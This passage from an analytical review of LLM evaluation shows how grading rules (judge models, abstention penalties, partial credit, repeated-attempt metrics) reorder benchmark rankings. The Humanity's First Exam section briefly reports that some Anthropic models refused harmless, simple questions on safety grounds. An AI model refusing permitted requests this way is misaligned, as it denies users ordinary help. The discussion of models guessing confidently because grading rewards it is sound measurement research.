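| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.45 | 82.95 | +3.1 | +9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.93 | 79.29 | +2.5 | +6.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro moved from third place to first, and the other four models kept their order. Eight of the ten model pairs stayed in the same order, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.6. Most of the reordering came from the hard problems. All five models gained between 1.5 and 3.3 points on the easiest quarter. On the hardest quarter, Gemini 3 Pro gained 12 points while Kimi K2 Thinking lost almost 4.

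Kimi K2 Thinking scored 3.6 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro with Omni-Judge as the grader, but 3.1 points lower with GPT-5 mini. The 95% intervals for the two models don't overlap under either judge. These intervals account for chance in the choice of problems but not for errors by the grader.

To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. In 14 cases, the test itself was at fault, usually because its reference answer was wrong or incomplete. Among the rest, they found 84 judge errors, of which Omni-Judge made 81 (96.4%). Most often, it failed to recognize that two answers were equal, or it treated unequal answers as equal.

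The 96.4% error rate for Omni-Judge applies only to a sample of answers on which the two judges disagreed, and they agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers. The sample also leaves out any answers that both judges misgraded in the same way.

The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, but its two scores differ by only about 1 point, or 44 answers. GPT-5 mini must therefore have accepted about 191 answers that Omni-Judge rejected, and rejected about 147 that Omni-Judge accepted. If GPT-5 mini's verdicts are taken as correct, Omni-Judge missed about 5% of GPT-5's correct answers and accepted more than a fifth of its wrong ones. Because these errors nearly canceled out, the total scores alone would suggest that the judges agreed about GPT-5.

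This audit is limited because it covers only GPT-5, which dropped one place. Nobody checked the disagreements over Gemini 3 Pro, whose 6.5-point gain produced the new ranking. Omni-Judge probably made the same kinds of errors there, and the ranking based on GPT-5 mini's grades is more credible than Omni-Judge's. But GPT-5 mini might also have marked some of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers as correct. A labeled sample of each model's answers would settle this, and researchers could use it to correct the scores.

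Both judges put DeepSeek v3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the last two places, so Ballon and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that Omni-Judge can't distinguish the models' abilities on this test.

### Three disputed answers

In one of the disputed problems, a cone-shaped flask holds some water. The water is 1 inch deep when the flask stands on its base and 2 inches deep when it stands on its tip. The task is to find the height of the cone.

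Let the height be *h*. The volume of a cone of fixed shape grows with the cube of its height. With the flask on its base, the empty part is a small cone of height *h* − 1, so the water's volume is proportional to *h*³ − (*h* − 1)³. With the flask on its tip, the water itself forms a cone of height 2, so its volume is proportional to 2³. Therefore

*h*³ − (*h* − 1)³ = 8, which simplifies to 3*h*² − 3*h* − 7 = 0.

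GPT-5 gave the correct positive solution, *h* = (3 + √93)/6, or about 2.11 inches. The reference answer, 1/2 + √93/6, is the same number because 1/2 equals 3/6. Omni-Judge marked the response incorrect, citing a nonexistent error in handling the equations. GPT-5 mini rewrote 1/2 as 3/6 and accepted the answer. An algebra-based checker such as Math-Verify should also accept it, so here a trained judge did worse than a fixed rule would have.

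Another dispute was much harder to settle, because comparing the answer with the reference required a proof. The reference answer was a sum, with the smaller of *n* + 1 − *i* and 2*i* − 1 as its *i*-th term. GPT-5's answer was *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. For *n* = 4, the terms are 1, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 7, and 20/3 also rounds up to 7. The mathematicians worked out a proof, with help from five language models, that the two expressions are always equal. GPT-5 mini had accepted the answer, while Omni-Judge had rejected it partly because only one of the two expressions involved rounding up.

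In a third case, the stronger judge, GPT-5 mini, gave the worse verdict. The problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference answer lists four pairs, none containing a number larger than 3. GPT-5 described an infinite family that includes 9 and 2, which satisfy the condition because 81 + 4 = 85 is a multiple of 18 − 1 = 17. GPT-5 mini rejected this complete answer because it was instructed to trust the reference answer. Omni-Judge accepted it, but only because the family included the four listed pairs.

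It still makes sense to tell the judge to trust the reference answer, because a judge free to overrule it would introduce its own mathematical mistakes. But every error in the reference answers then carries over into the scores. These errors hurt a strong model's score most, because it is the most likely to find the correct answer where the test's makers did not.

Neither judge did well on problems that couldn't be graded by matching. Of the 61 problems that originally came with an image, GPT-5 answered 28 by saying that it lacked the information to solve them. Ballon and colleagues confirmed that the information was missing. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses incorrect, and Omni-Judge marked 27 incorrect.

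### Twelve models under three rules

Pall's test, IndiaFinBench, has 406 questions about documents from India's securities regulator and central bank, each with the relevant passage. Depending on the question, the model must find a rule or a deadline, do arithmetic, identify which version of a rule applied on a given date, or, in 62 questions, decide whether two passages contradict each other.

Pall scored the same responses from twelve models under three rules. The first, string matching, accepts a response if its text is identical to the reference answer after clean-up, if its wording largely overlaps with that answer, or if it has exactly the same numbers. The second uses the verdict of a judge model, Microsoft's phi4-mini. The third accepts a response if either of the first two does. The judge doesn't grade the 62 contradiction questions, which have yes-or-no answers, so their marks are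 the same under all three rules.

| Score in % | String matching | Judge | Either accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.66 | 89.66 | 96.55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.47 | 92.36 | 97.29 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 83.74 | 88.67 | 98.03 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 83.25 | 94.33 | 97.54 |
| Kimi K2 | 81.53 | 93.35 | 97.78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.82 | 87.19 | 94.09 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 78.08 | 93.60 | 96.31 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77.09 | 93.84 | 97.54 |
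| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.85 | 93.10 | 97.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.11 | 94.83 | 96.55 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.86 | 91.38 | 95.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.12 | 92.36 | 98.03 |

The rank correlation between the first two columns is −0.273. Gemini 2.5 Pro rises from tenth place to first. Gemini 2.5 Flash gets the same score from both rules, but nine models overtake it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill is last under string matching, tied for seventh under the judge, and tied for first when an answer has to pass only one of the two rules.

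The negative correlation suggests that the judge tends to reverse the order, but the evidence is weak. With only twelve models, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this far from zero 39% of the time (p = 0.39). An approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.7 to 0.4, so the data are consistent with a reversal, no relationship or a weak positive one, but not with close agreement.

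Many of the models also have similar scores. Under string matching, the bottom seven are within 4 points of each other, and Pall found them largely indistinguishable. Under the judge, the top six are within 2 points.

### Why rescuing failures can only raise a score

Under the third rule, a response gets a mark of 1 if either string matching or the judge gives it a 1. Its mark and the total score are therefore never lower than they would be with either grader alone. As with the staged graders described earlier, the miss rate can only fall and the false acceptance rate can only rise.

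DeepSeek-R1-Distill's score depends heavily on the grading rule. String matching accepted 305 of the model's 406 responses. The judge graded 344 of the 406, including 99 that string matching had rejected, and accepted 93 of those 99. Adding these 93 to the 305 gives 398, or 98.03%. But the judge also rejected about 23 responses that string matching had accepted, which brings the judge's own total down to 375, or 92.36%.

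LLaMA-3.3-70B also reaches 398. The judge rejected about 38 of its responses that string matching accepted, which is why this model ranks second to last under the judge alone. Those rejections don't count under the third rule, so the two models tie, although the judge separates them by almost 4 points.

Pall includes the third rule to show its effect and does not recommend it. But a harness that sends a judge only the responses that fail string matching uses the same rule, and this is a natural design because it saves money. The rule works well if string matching almost never accepts a wrong answer. In IndiaFinBench, a large overlap in wording is enough to pass, so a response that repeats most of the reference answer but changes a date might pass. Checking a sample of the responses that string matching accepted would show how often this happens.

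### How far to trust the IndiaFinBench result

The judge, phi4-mini, is the main weakness. It has only 3.8 billion parameters, and Pall chose it partly because it shares no model family with the twelve models tested. Pall compared its verdicts with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 874 responses that string matching had rejected, and the two judges agreed on 79.9% of them. Pall then graded the 174 responses on which they disagreed, siding with Gemini 56.9% of the time and with phi4-mini 43.1%. Two other people also graded a subset of these responses, and there the majority of the three human graders agreed with each judge almost equally often.

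The sample of disputed responses included 14 from DeepSeek-R1-Distill. The judge had accepted ten of them, and Pall considered seven of those wrong. These were the hardest cases, so that share doesn't apply to all 93 rescued responses, but some of the model's rise probably comes from the judge's errors.

Pall also ran the judge with two stricter rounding rules, one that allowed a difference of 0.1% and one that allowed none. The correlation with string matching stayed low, at −0.13 and −0.32. Eleven of the twelve models scored higher when the judge allowed no rounding than when it allowed 1%. LLaMA-3.3-70B, for example, scored 94.33% with no rounding and 88.67% with the 1% allowance. A looser rule should accept every answer that a stricter one accepts, so a judge that followed its instructions consistently could not give lower scores under the looser rule. The change of wording seems to have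 affected verdicts that had nothing to do with rounding. Differences of a few points under this judge are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

The test conditions also differed between models. Most had output limits between 200 and 2,048 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had none, and the software stored only the first 200 to 500 characters of each response. Pall later reran eleven of the models with a 512-token limit and stored their full responses. Ten of the eleven string-matching scores changed by 4.2 points or less. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's score rose from 75.12% to 85.71%, which put it in second place among the eleven.

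The study's most dramatic case therefore depends on one set of responses. DeepSeek-R1-Distill originally had the largest stated output limit, so a short limit can't explain its low score. Its new responses were often shorter, and its hosting company may have changed how it ran the model. Pall could not determine the cause.

After accounting for the type of question and the model, Pall found that the length of a response did not predict whether the judge would accept it after the matching rule had rejected it. Length could have explained the gap between the two rules, because a response with several lines of working is harder to match with a short reference answer, and the prompt for arithmetic questions included an instruction to show the steps. Pall's examples of answers that only the judge accepted include "50%" where the reference answer was "fifty per cent", and answers that were shorter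 than the reference. These examples don't show which kind of difference was most often responsible.

Despite these faults, the study is good evidence that string matching and a judge can produce very different rankings from the same text, but it doesn't reliably show which of the twelve models is best.

### Where a change of grader made little difference

KCSAT-ML is a much easier test for a judge because most of its answers are whole numbers. Park and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade 339 exam problems, 227 of which have a whole-number answer that fixed rules can also check. Testing many models and settings produced 95,072 responses. The rules found a final answer in 70,431 of them, and the results matched GPT-5's grades in 99.31% of cases.

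Of the 483 disagreements, 463 occurred where the final answer was not clearly marked and the rules had to infer it from a phrase that resembled an answer or from the last line. The rules and the judge disagreed on only 20 of the 44,982 responses where the answer was in a box or stood alone. Park and colleagues found that the rules had typically picked up an intermediate number from a long solution, so most of the errors seem to come from the rules' extraction of answers.

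The judge accepted 351 responses that the rules rejected, and rejected 132 that the rules accepted. Park and colleagues see no systematic tendency, although the imbalance is nearly three to one. An extractor that picks up wrong numbers would produce this imbalance even if the judge made no errors. The comparison leaves out every problem whose answer is a fraction or an expression, and the quarter of responses in which the rules found no answer. It compares individual verdicts and doesn't report rankings.

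Petrov and colleagues compared two judges to see whether either favored models from its own company. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast both graded two OpenAI models and two xAI models on 501 false theorems. The table gives the share of theorems that each model tried to prove without identifying them as false, so lower is better.

| Judge | GPT-5 | o4-mini | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
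| GPT-5 mini | 28.5% | 46.3% | 39.6% | 43.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 28.7% | 46.1% | 40.0% | 43.3% |

The two judges' figures differ by at most 0.4 points, or two theorems, and give the same order. Grok 4 Fast graded the two xAI models slightly more harshly than GPT-5 mini did, so it did not favor its own family. The judges sorted responses by behavior rather than comparing final answers, but they were also given the original, true version of each theorem, which served much like a reference answer.

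Omni-MATH-2 also gives some indirect evidence on whether judges favor models from their own family. When GPT-5 mini replaced Omni-Judge, GPT-5's score rose by 1.1 points, while those of Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by 4.4 to 6.5. If GPT-5 mini favored its own family, the effect was too small to keep GPT-5 from falling one place in the ranking. Neither result rules out such favoritism by other judges, or on answers that leave more room for opinion.

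The agreement reported in *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is weaker than its headline figure. The benchmark gives models photographs, voice recordings and short texts about several people, then asks about one person. In 391 of its 750 questions, the answer is in the material, and GPT-5.4-mini judges the response. In the other 359, the person is missing from the material and the model should decline to answer, so a simple keyword search checks whether it declined.

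The researchers replaced the judge with GPT-5.6-sol and ranked the eleven models again. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.91 for accuracy on all questions, but only 0.66 for accuracy on the questions the judge graded. The first figure is higher at least partly because the keyword search graded almost half of the questions, and changing the judge could not affect those grades. With a third judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlations with the original order were 0.89 and 0.63. The same model ranked first each time.

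### What separates these cases

Problem difficulty has the clearest effect, because in Omni-MATH-2 it varied while the judges, their prompts and the tested models stayed the same. Scores for four of the five models changed more on the hardest quarter of the problems than on the easiest quarter, and GPT-5's score changed by an equally large amount in the opposite direction. Harder problems may also have more complicated answers, so some of the effect could come from the form of the answers.

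The type of answer also affects how often graders agree. GPT-5 and fixed rules agreed on more than 99% of whole-number answers in KCSAT-ML. In Omni-Persona, where the answers are free text, Oh and colleagues found that two OpenAI judges agreed on between 81% and 92% of responses, depending on which model had written them. Disagreement at that rate could change the ranking of models with similar scores.

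A capable judge helps, but a model's size doesn't reliably predict how well it grades. The two large reorderings involved Omni-Judge and phi4-mini, while the closest agreement involved GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast. Yet in Chandak and colleagues' comparison on MATH, Qwen3-1.7B, which is less than half the size of phi4-mini, agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based program. A small judge may be good enough for short mathematical answers but not for a paragraph about dividend rules. None of these studies varied the judge's ability and the type of answer independently, so they can't show which matters more.

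Under either judge, the four models in the BrokenMath comparison are at least 2.8 points apart, so a shift of 0.4 points could not have reordered them. The same shift could reorder several of the leading models in IndiaFinBench, whose scores are closer together.

All of these judges had a reference answer or something close to one, and judging is much harder without it. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected research-level mathematics problems, each with nine solutions by language models, of which four were correct. Judge models rated each solution from 1 to 10 without seeing the reference answer. Depending on the judge, the top-rated solution was correct 61% to 72% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice.

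## Credit for abstaining, partial answers and repeated attempts

A model's score depends on how its marks are combined, even when every answer has been marked correctly. The usual score is the average of the marks, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Other rules subtract points for wrong answers, give credit for parts of an answer, or combine several attempts at the same question.

### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

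Suppose model A answers all 100 questions on a test, 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly. Model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 35. A leads on accuracy, 60% to 55%. If the grader deducts *p* points for each wrong answer and nothing for abstaining, A scores 60 − 40*p* and B scores 55 − 10*p*. The scores are equal when *p* is one sixth, and B leads at any higher penalty. With a penalty of one point, B leads 45 to 20.

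A may lead on accuracy only because it guesses more often. B would overtake A if it got six of its 35 unanswered questions right, and random guessing on a four-option test would get about nine of them right.

LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks published in 2024, includes an "insufficient information" option in its multiple-choice questions and reports three measures. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, precision is the share of those answers that are correct, and accuracy is the share of all questions it gets right. Accuracy is therefore coverage times precision. Model A has 100% coverage and 60% precision, while model B has 65% coverage and about 85% precision. Precision isn't enough on its own, because a model that answered one easy question correctly and declined the rest would score 100%.

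Accuracy alone can miss a drop in wrong answers. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) gave models a tool that supplies evidence from the life sciences and tested them on four LAB-Bench datasets. GPT-4o's average accuracy hardly changed, from 35.2% to 35.3%, but its coverage (the share of questions it answered) fell from 70.2% to 64.8%, and its precision (the share of those answers that were correct) rose from 49.0% to 54.0%. Its share of wrong answers, calculated as coverage minus accuracy, fell from 35.0% to 29.5%. The stronger GPT-5.4 answered more questions with the tool, with coverage up 6.8 points and precision unchanged. The scores without the tool come from the full test and those with it from the public 80%, so some of these changes may reflect the different sets of questions.

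### The argument that accuracy rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary grading helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, then a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that developers tune to do well on such tests will learn to guess.

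They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for declining to answer. One of the nine is Omni-MATH, where the judge models discussed earlier marked GPT-5 wrong for correctly saying that a problem lacked information. The exception, WildBench, grades responses on a scale from 1 to 10, but a response that admits ignorance may still score lower than a fair one containing made-up facts.

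Kalai and colleagues don't think another specialized test of hallucination would help much, because the main benchmarks would still reward guessing. They want those benchmarks to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *c* then expects

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3), and 90% gives 9. The one-sixth penalty at which A and B tie corresponds to a threshold of one in seven. A user who wants answers only when they are more likely right than wrong should therefore prefer B by a wide margin.

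Whether a test states the threshold affects the rankings. Without a stated threshold, the winner depends partly on which model's level of caution happens to suit the penalty. A model that accurately estimates its chance of being right can adapt to a stated threshold, and the same model could come first at every threshold.

The mathematics is hard to dispute, but it only describes what a model should do to maximize its score, not how much of the guessing in real models comes from benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues also give other causes, including errors in the training data and facts that appear too rarely to learn. In an early reply, Peter Kirgis of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that tests AI agents, checked OpenAI's related claim that GPT-5 is better calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy more closely. On AssistantBench, a test of web search, GPT-5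 guessed less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3 and had higher precision. This result supports the claim about GPT-5 but provides little evidence on whether grading rules caused the earlier guessing.

Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it causes, which differs between a trivia game and a prescription, and that any single number is somewhat arbitrary. They argue that grading stays objective as long as each question includes its confidence threshold.

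### AA-Omniscience: two orders from one test

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident and says that declining is better than being wrong. A judge model labels each response correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Partially correct answers count as 0, the same as declining.

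At launch, the model with the highest accuracy did not have the highest index. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 31% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | about 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 |

The hallucination rate is how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of a partial answer or none, among the questions it failed to get right. It is easy to mistake for the share of answers that are wrong. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to about half of all the questions.

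Claude 4.1 Opus would overtake GPT-5 at a penalty of about one sixth of a point, though this figure is rough because the percentages are rounded. It would overtake Grok 4 at a penalty of nearly 0.4. The change of leader therefore doesn't depend on setting the penalty at a full point, which is one reason to take it seriously.

Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score 0 on the index, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models tested. In practice, models answered too often. All but one attempted at least 65% of the questions, although none got more than 39% right and the prompt warned them against guessing. This fits Kalai and colleagues' view that models act as if they are always taking an exam, but it would also fit models that can't tell which facts they know.

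Since then, the model with the highest accuracy has often differed from the one leading the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) at one point listed GPT-5.5 first on accuracy with 57%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the index until June 2026. In a later Artificial Analysis listing, Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy with 67%, but GPT-6 Astra was ahead on the index by 44 to 43.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version of the test on both measures, with 79% accuracy and a score of 67. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly and has a hallucination rate of around 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at its medium setting. Fable 5.2 leads because it answers more questions correctly, which leaves fewer to get wrong, and not because it is more likely to abstain when it doesn't have the answer.

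A higher penalty would change this. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, as a 90% threshold requires, Fable 5.2's current answers would score about −29, lower than a model that never answered. But it might decline far more often if the prompt stated that penalty, so we can't infer its rank on such a test from its current answers.

Version 5 of the overall Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026) also weighs knowledge and caution separately, giving AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5%. If non-hallucination is one minus the hallucination rate, a model that declined every question would earn the full 5%, even though it would score zero on the combined AA-Omniscience index.

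### Twenty steps and one mark

Graders face a similar choice about partial credit. Suppose an answer has 20 steps, and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. If each correct step earns one twentieth of a point, the model's expected score equals its step accuracy. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the model earns a point only if all 20 steps are right, so its expected score is its step accuracy raised to the 20th power.

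| Step accuracy | Score under all-or-nothing marking |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

Increasing step accuracy from 95% to 99% raises the all-or-nothing score by 46 points, but the effect of increasing step accuracy from 50% to 80% would be barely detectable on a test with a few hundred questions.

In AA-Paperclip, a benchmark by Artificial Analysis (2026), models extract facts from documents such as receipts and resumes and make decisions about them. A document counts as correct only if all 15 answers about it are right. A model with 98% accuracy per answer and independent errors would get 74% of the documents right. The Virology Capabilities Test also gives credit for a question only if the model judges every statement in it correctly.

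If every model's errors were independent and equally likely at each step, step-by-step credit and all-or-nothing scoring would produce the same ranking, because a model with higher step accuracy would also be more likely to get every step right. The ranking can change when errors cluster. Suppose that on 20-step problems, model C gets 95% of steps right with independent errors, while model D gets every step right in 90% of its answers and every step wrong in the rest. C has the higher step accuracy, 95% to 90%, but D scores 90% under all-or-nothing scoring and C scores about 36%.

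Both orders are valid, but they suit different uses. An accountant who must redo any spreadsheet that contains an error would be better off with D, while the step scores would be more useful to a teacher who wants to know how much of a method each model has learned.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about how AI models improve. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored close to zero or chance and larger ones suddenly did well. If abilities appear this way, nobody can predict what the next model will do by extrapolating from the scores of earlier ones.

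The best-known challenge, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), argues that the jumps often come from the metric. If a model's chance of writing each token correctly rises smoothly with its size, its chance of writing a long answer perfectly stays near zero and then climbs steeply, as in the table above. Wei and colleagues had mentioned that exact matching could have this effect, but Schaeffer and colleagues developed this into a general explanation and tested it.

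"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 family models, replacing accuracy with edit distance, which counts how many tokens must change to make an answer correct. The same outputs showed steady improvement as model size increased. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps in ability occurred under two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the correct option had the highest probability. Choosing a strict enough metric also produced artificial jumps in image models.

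Jason Wei replied in a 2023 blog post that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer with one wrong digit is not half as useful. I think both sides are right. A smooth improvement in edit distance shows that the model's answers were getting closer all along, which helps with forecasting. But for someone who needs correct sums, the change from useless to useful is still abrupt.

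Later work found thresholds in performance that all-or-nothing marking can't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compares models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even under metrics that give gradual credit.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends on the probability a model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. The probability of the right answer can therefore rise predictably while accuracy does not. Partial credit removes some sudden jumps in scores, but researchers have to check a task's own outputs to see whether it removes a particular jump.

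### One try, any try or every try

Repeated attempts allow yet another choice of rule. The same model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. Suppose it answers a question *n* times and is right *c* times. The chance that one randomly chosen attempt is correct, called pass@1, is *c*/*n*. For *k* attempts drawn from the *n*, there are two common measures:

- pass@*k*, the chance that at least one is correct, which is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)
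- pass^*k*, the chance that all are correct, which is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If a model answers correctly on five of six attempts, its pass@1 is 83%, its pass@4 is 100% and its pass^4 is 33%.

The way repeated attempts are scored can reverse a ranking even when every answer is graded correctly. Suppose model E always solves the same 80% of the questions and never solves the rest, while model F has an 85% chance of solving any question on each attempt. With one attempt per question, F leads by 85% to 80%. If a model gets four attempts and needs only one success, F leads by almost 100% to 80%. If all four attempts must succeed, E leads by 80% to 52%.

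Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds makes sense when something, such as a program that checks proofs, can pick out the correct attempt. The other two measures matter more to a person who asks a question once or a company that runs the same task thousands of times. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on scientific images, giving each model three attempts at each of 161 tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon got all three attempts right on 103 tasks, two more than GPT-6 Astra. Models that solved a similar number of tasks at least once differed much more in how consistently they solved them.

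### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a benchmark for consistency in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 simple tasks, such as counting coffee mugs in a picture or following a rule for rearranging letters. The tasks are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, layout or other details but require the same skill.

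The makers kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it, and kept a family of questions only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail at everyday requests. Each of eighteen models answered every question six times without tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers.

The strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model succeeds in all 16 attempts at a family of questions, with four attempts per question. The table lists ten of the 18 models in order of one-try accuracy.

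| Score in % | One try | Any success in four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 83.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1 | 97.8 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 80.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.7 | 96.6 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1 | 96.4 | 76.6 |
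| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 63.0 |

The strict rule changes the scores a great deal but barely changes the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points when every try must succeed. Only two of the 153 pairs among the 18 models swap places. Gemini 4 Carbon overtakes GPT-6.1 Sol, and Gemini 4 Argon overtakes GPT-6.1 Terra, both by margins that could easily be due to chance. Another pair, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6 Astra, is tied on one try.

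These models don't differ much in how their errors cluster, unlike E and F in the made-up example. Failing one question in a family is a weak predictor of whether a model will fail the others. For the 12 best models, the family score is only 2 to 8 points higher than it would be if failures on the four questions were independent. Low accuracy and low consistency therefore mostly occur together.

GPT-6.2 Astra is a partial exception. Its one-try accuracy is 97.8%, so if its errors were spread randomly over all its attempts, it would have about a 70% chance of answering a question correctly 16 times in a row. It does so on 92.4% of questions because it tends to fail the same few every time. GPT-6.2 Sol is less consistent, but it would rank first if models got credit for solving a question at least once in four tries, although its half-point lead could be due to chance.

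Counting any success across a family is useless for ranking these models, because 14 of the 18 score 100%. Kelly and colleagues take this as evidence that models rarely lack the ability to do simple tasks. That reading is generous, because a model gets full credit for a family after one success in 16 attempts at four different questions. Also, on average, about half of the shortfall in the strict score comes from questions that a model failed all six times.

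People solved 90.8% of the original questions in the final set, below the one-try accuracy of every model in the table. But each person tried a question only once and saw none of the variants, so the study can't show whether people would do better than the models over 16 attempts.

The scoring of refusals affects the ranking slightly more than requiring consistency does. Anthropic's models sometimes refused harmless questions for safety reasons, and each refusal counts as a failure. Treating refusals, cut-off responses and software errors as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5 from 63.0% to 67.4% and swap three neighboring pairs of models. Kelly and colleagues keep the stricter rule because they see no good reason to refuse such simple requests. A refusal here doesn't protect the user from a likely wrong answer, the way "I don't know" does on a hard factual question.

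Requiring 16 successes in a row also multiplies the effect of grading errors. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the failures, and it flagged about 3% of the wrong answers, or 0.3% of all responses, as possibly correct. If the judge wrongly rejected 0.3% of responses at random, a perfect model would score 99.7% on one try but about 95% on the family score. Such errors are probably concentrated in a few ambiguous questions, so they would affect fewer families. Claude reviewed only the failures, so it could not find wrong answers that the judge had accepted.

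## How often the order changes and how to correct for grading errors

The strict scoring in Humanity's First Exam barely changed the order of the models, but other rule changes have altered rankings far more. Rank correlations between two ways of grading the same responses range from 0.98, when UTBoost added tests to SWE-bench Verified, to −0.27 in IndiaFinBench. Much of this spread is explained by whether an error affects every model equally and how far apart the models' scores were to begin with.

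### Faults that every model shares

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems, which typically take a specialist several hours each. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, it released version 2 on June 12. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

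Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on version 2 of FrontierMath are "higher across the board", while the rankings are similar. It gives no rank correlation, so some neighboring models may have swapped places. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the new version with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on the harder Tier 4. Earlier in the year, GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record on the old version with 50% and 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The difference between those records overstates the effect of the corrections, because Fable 5 is also a stronger model.

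An error in a problem or its reference answer acts like a miss rate that is the same for every model, so it narrows the gaps between scores but keeps the order. If the flawed 42% of problems were a random selection and no model could get credit for them, a 10-point lead would have shrunk to 5.8 points. FrontierMath also avoids most of the format problems that change the order of models on other tests. A model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often as a whole number or an algebraic expression, so no extractor has to find the answer in its prose.

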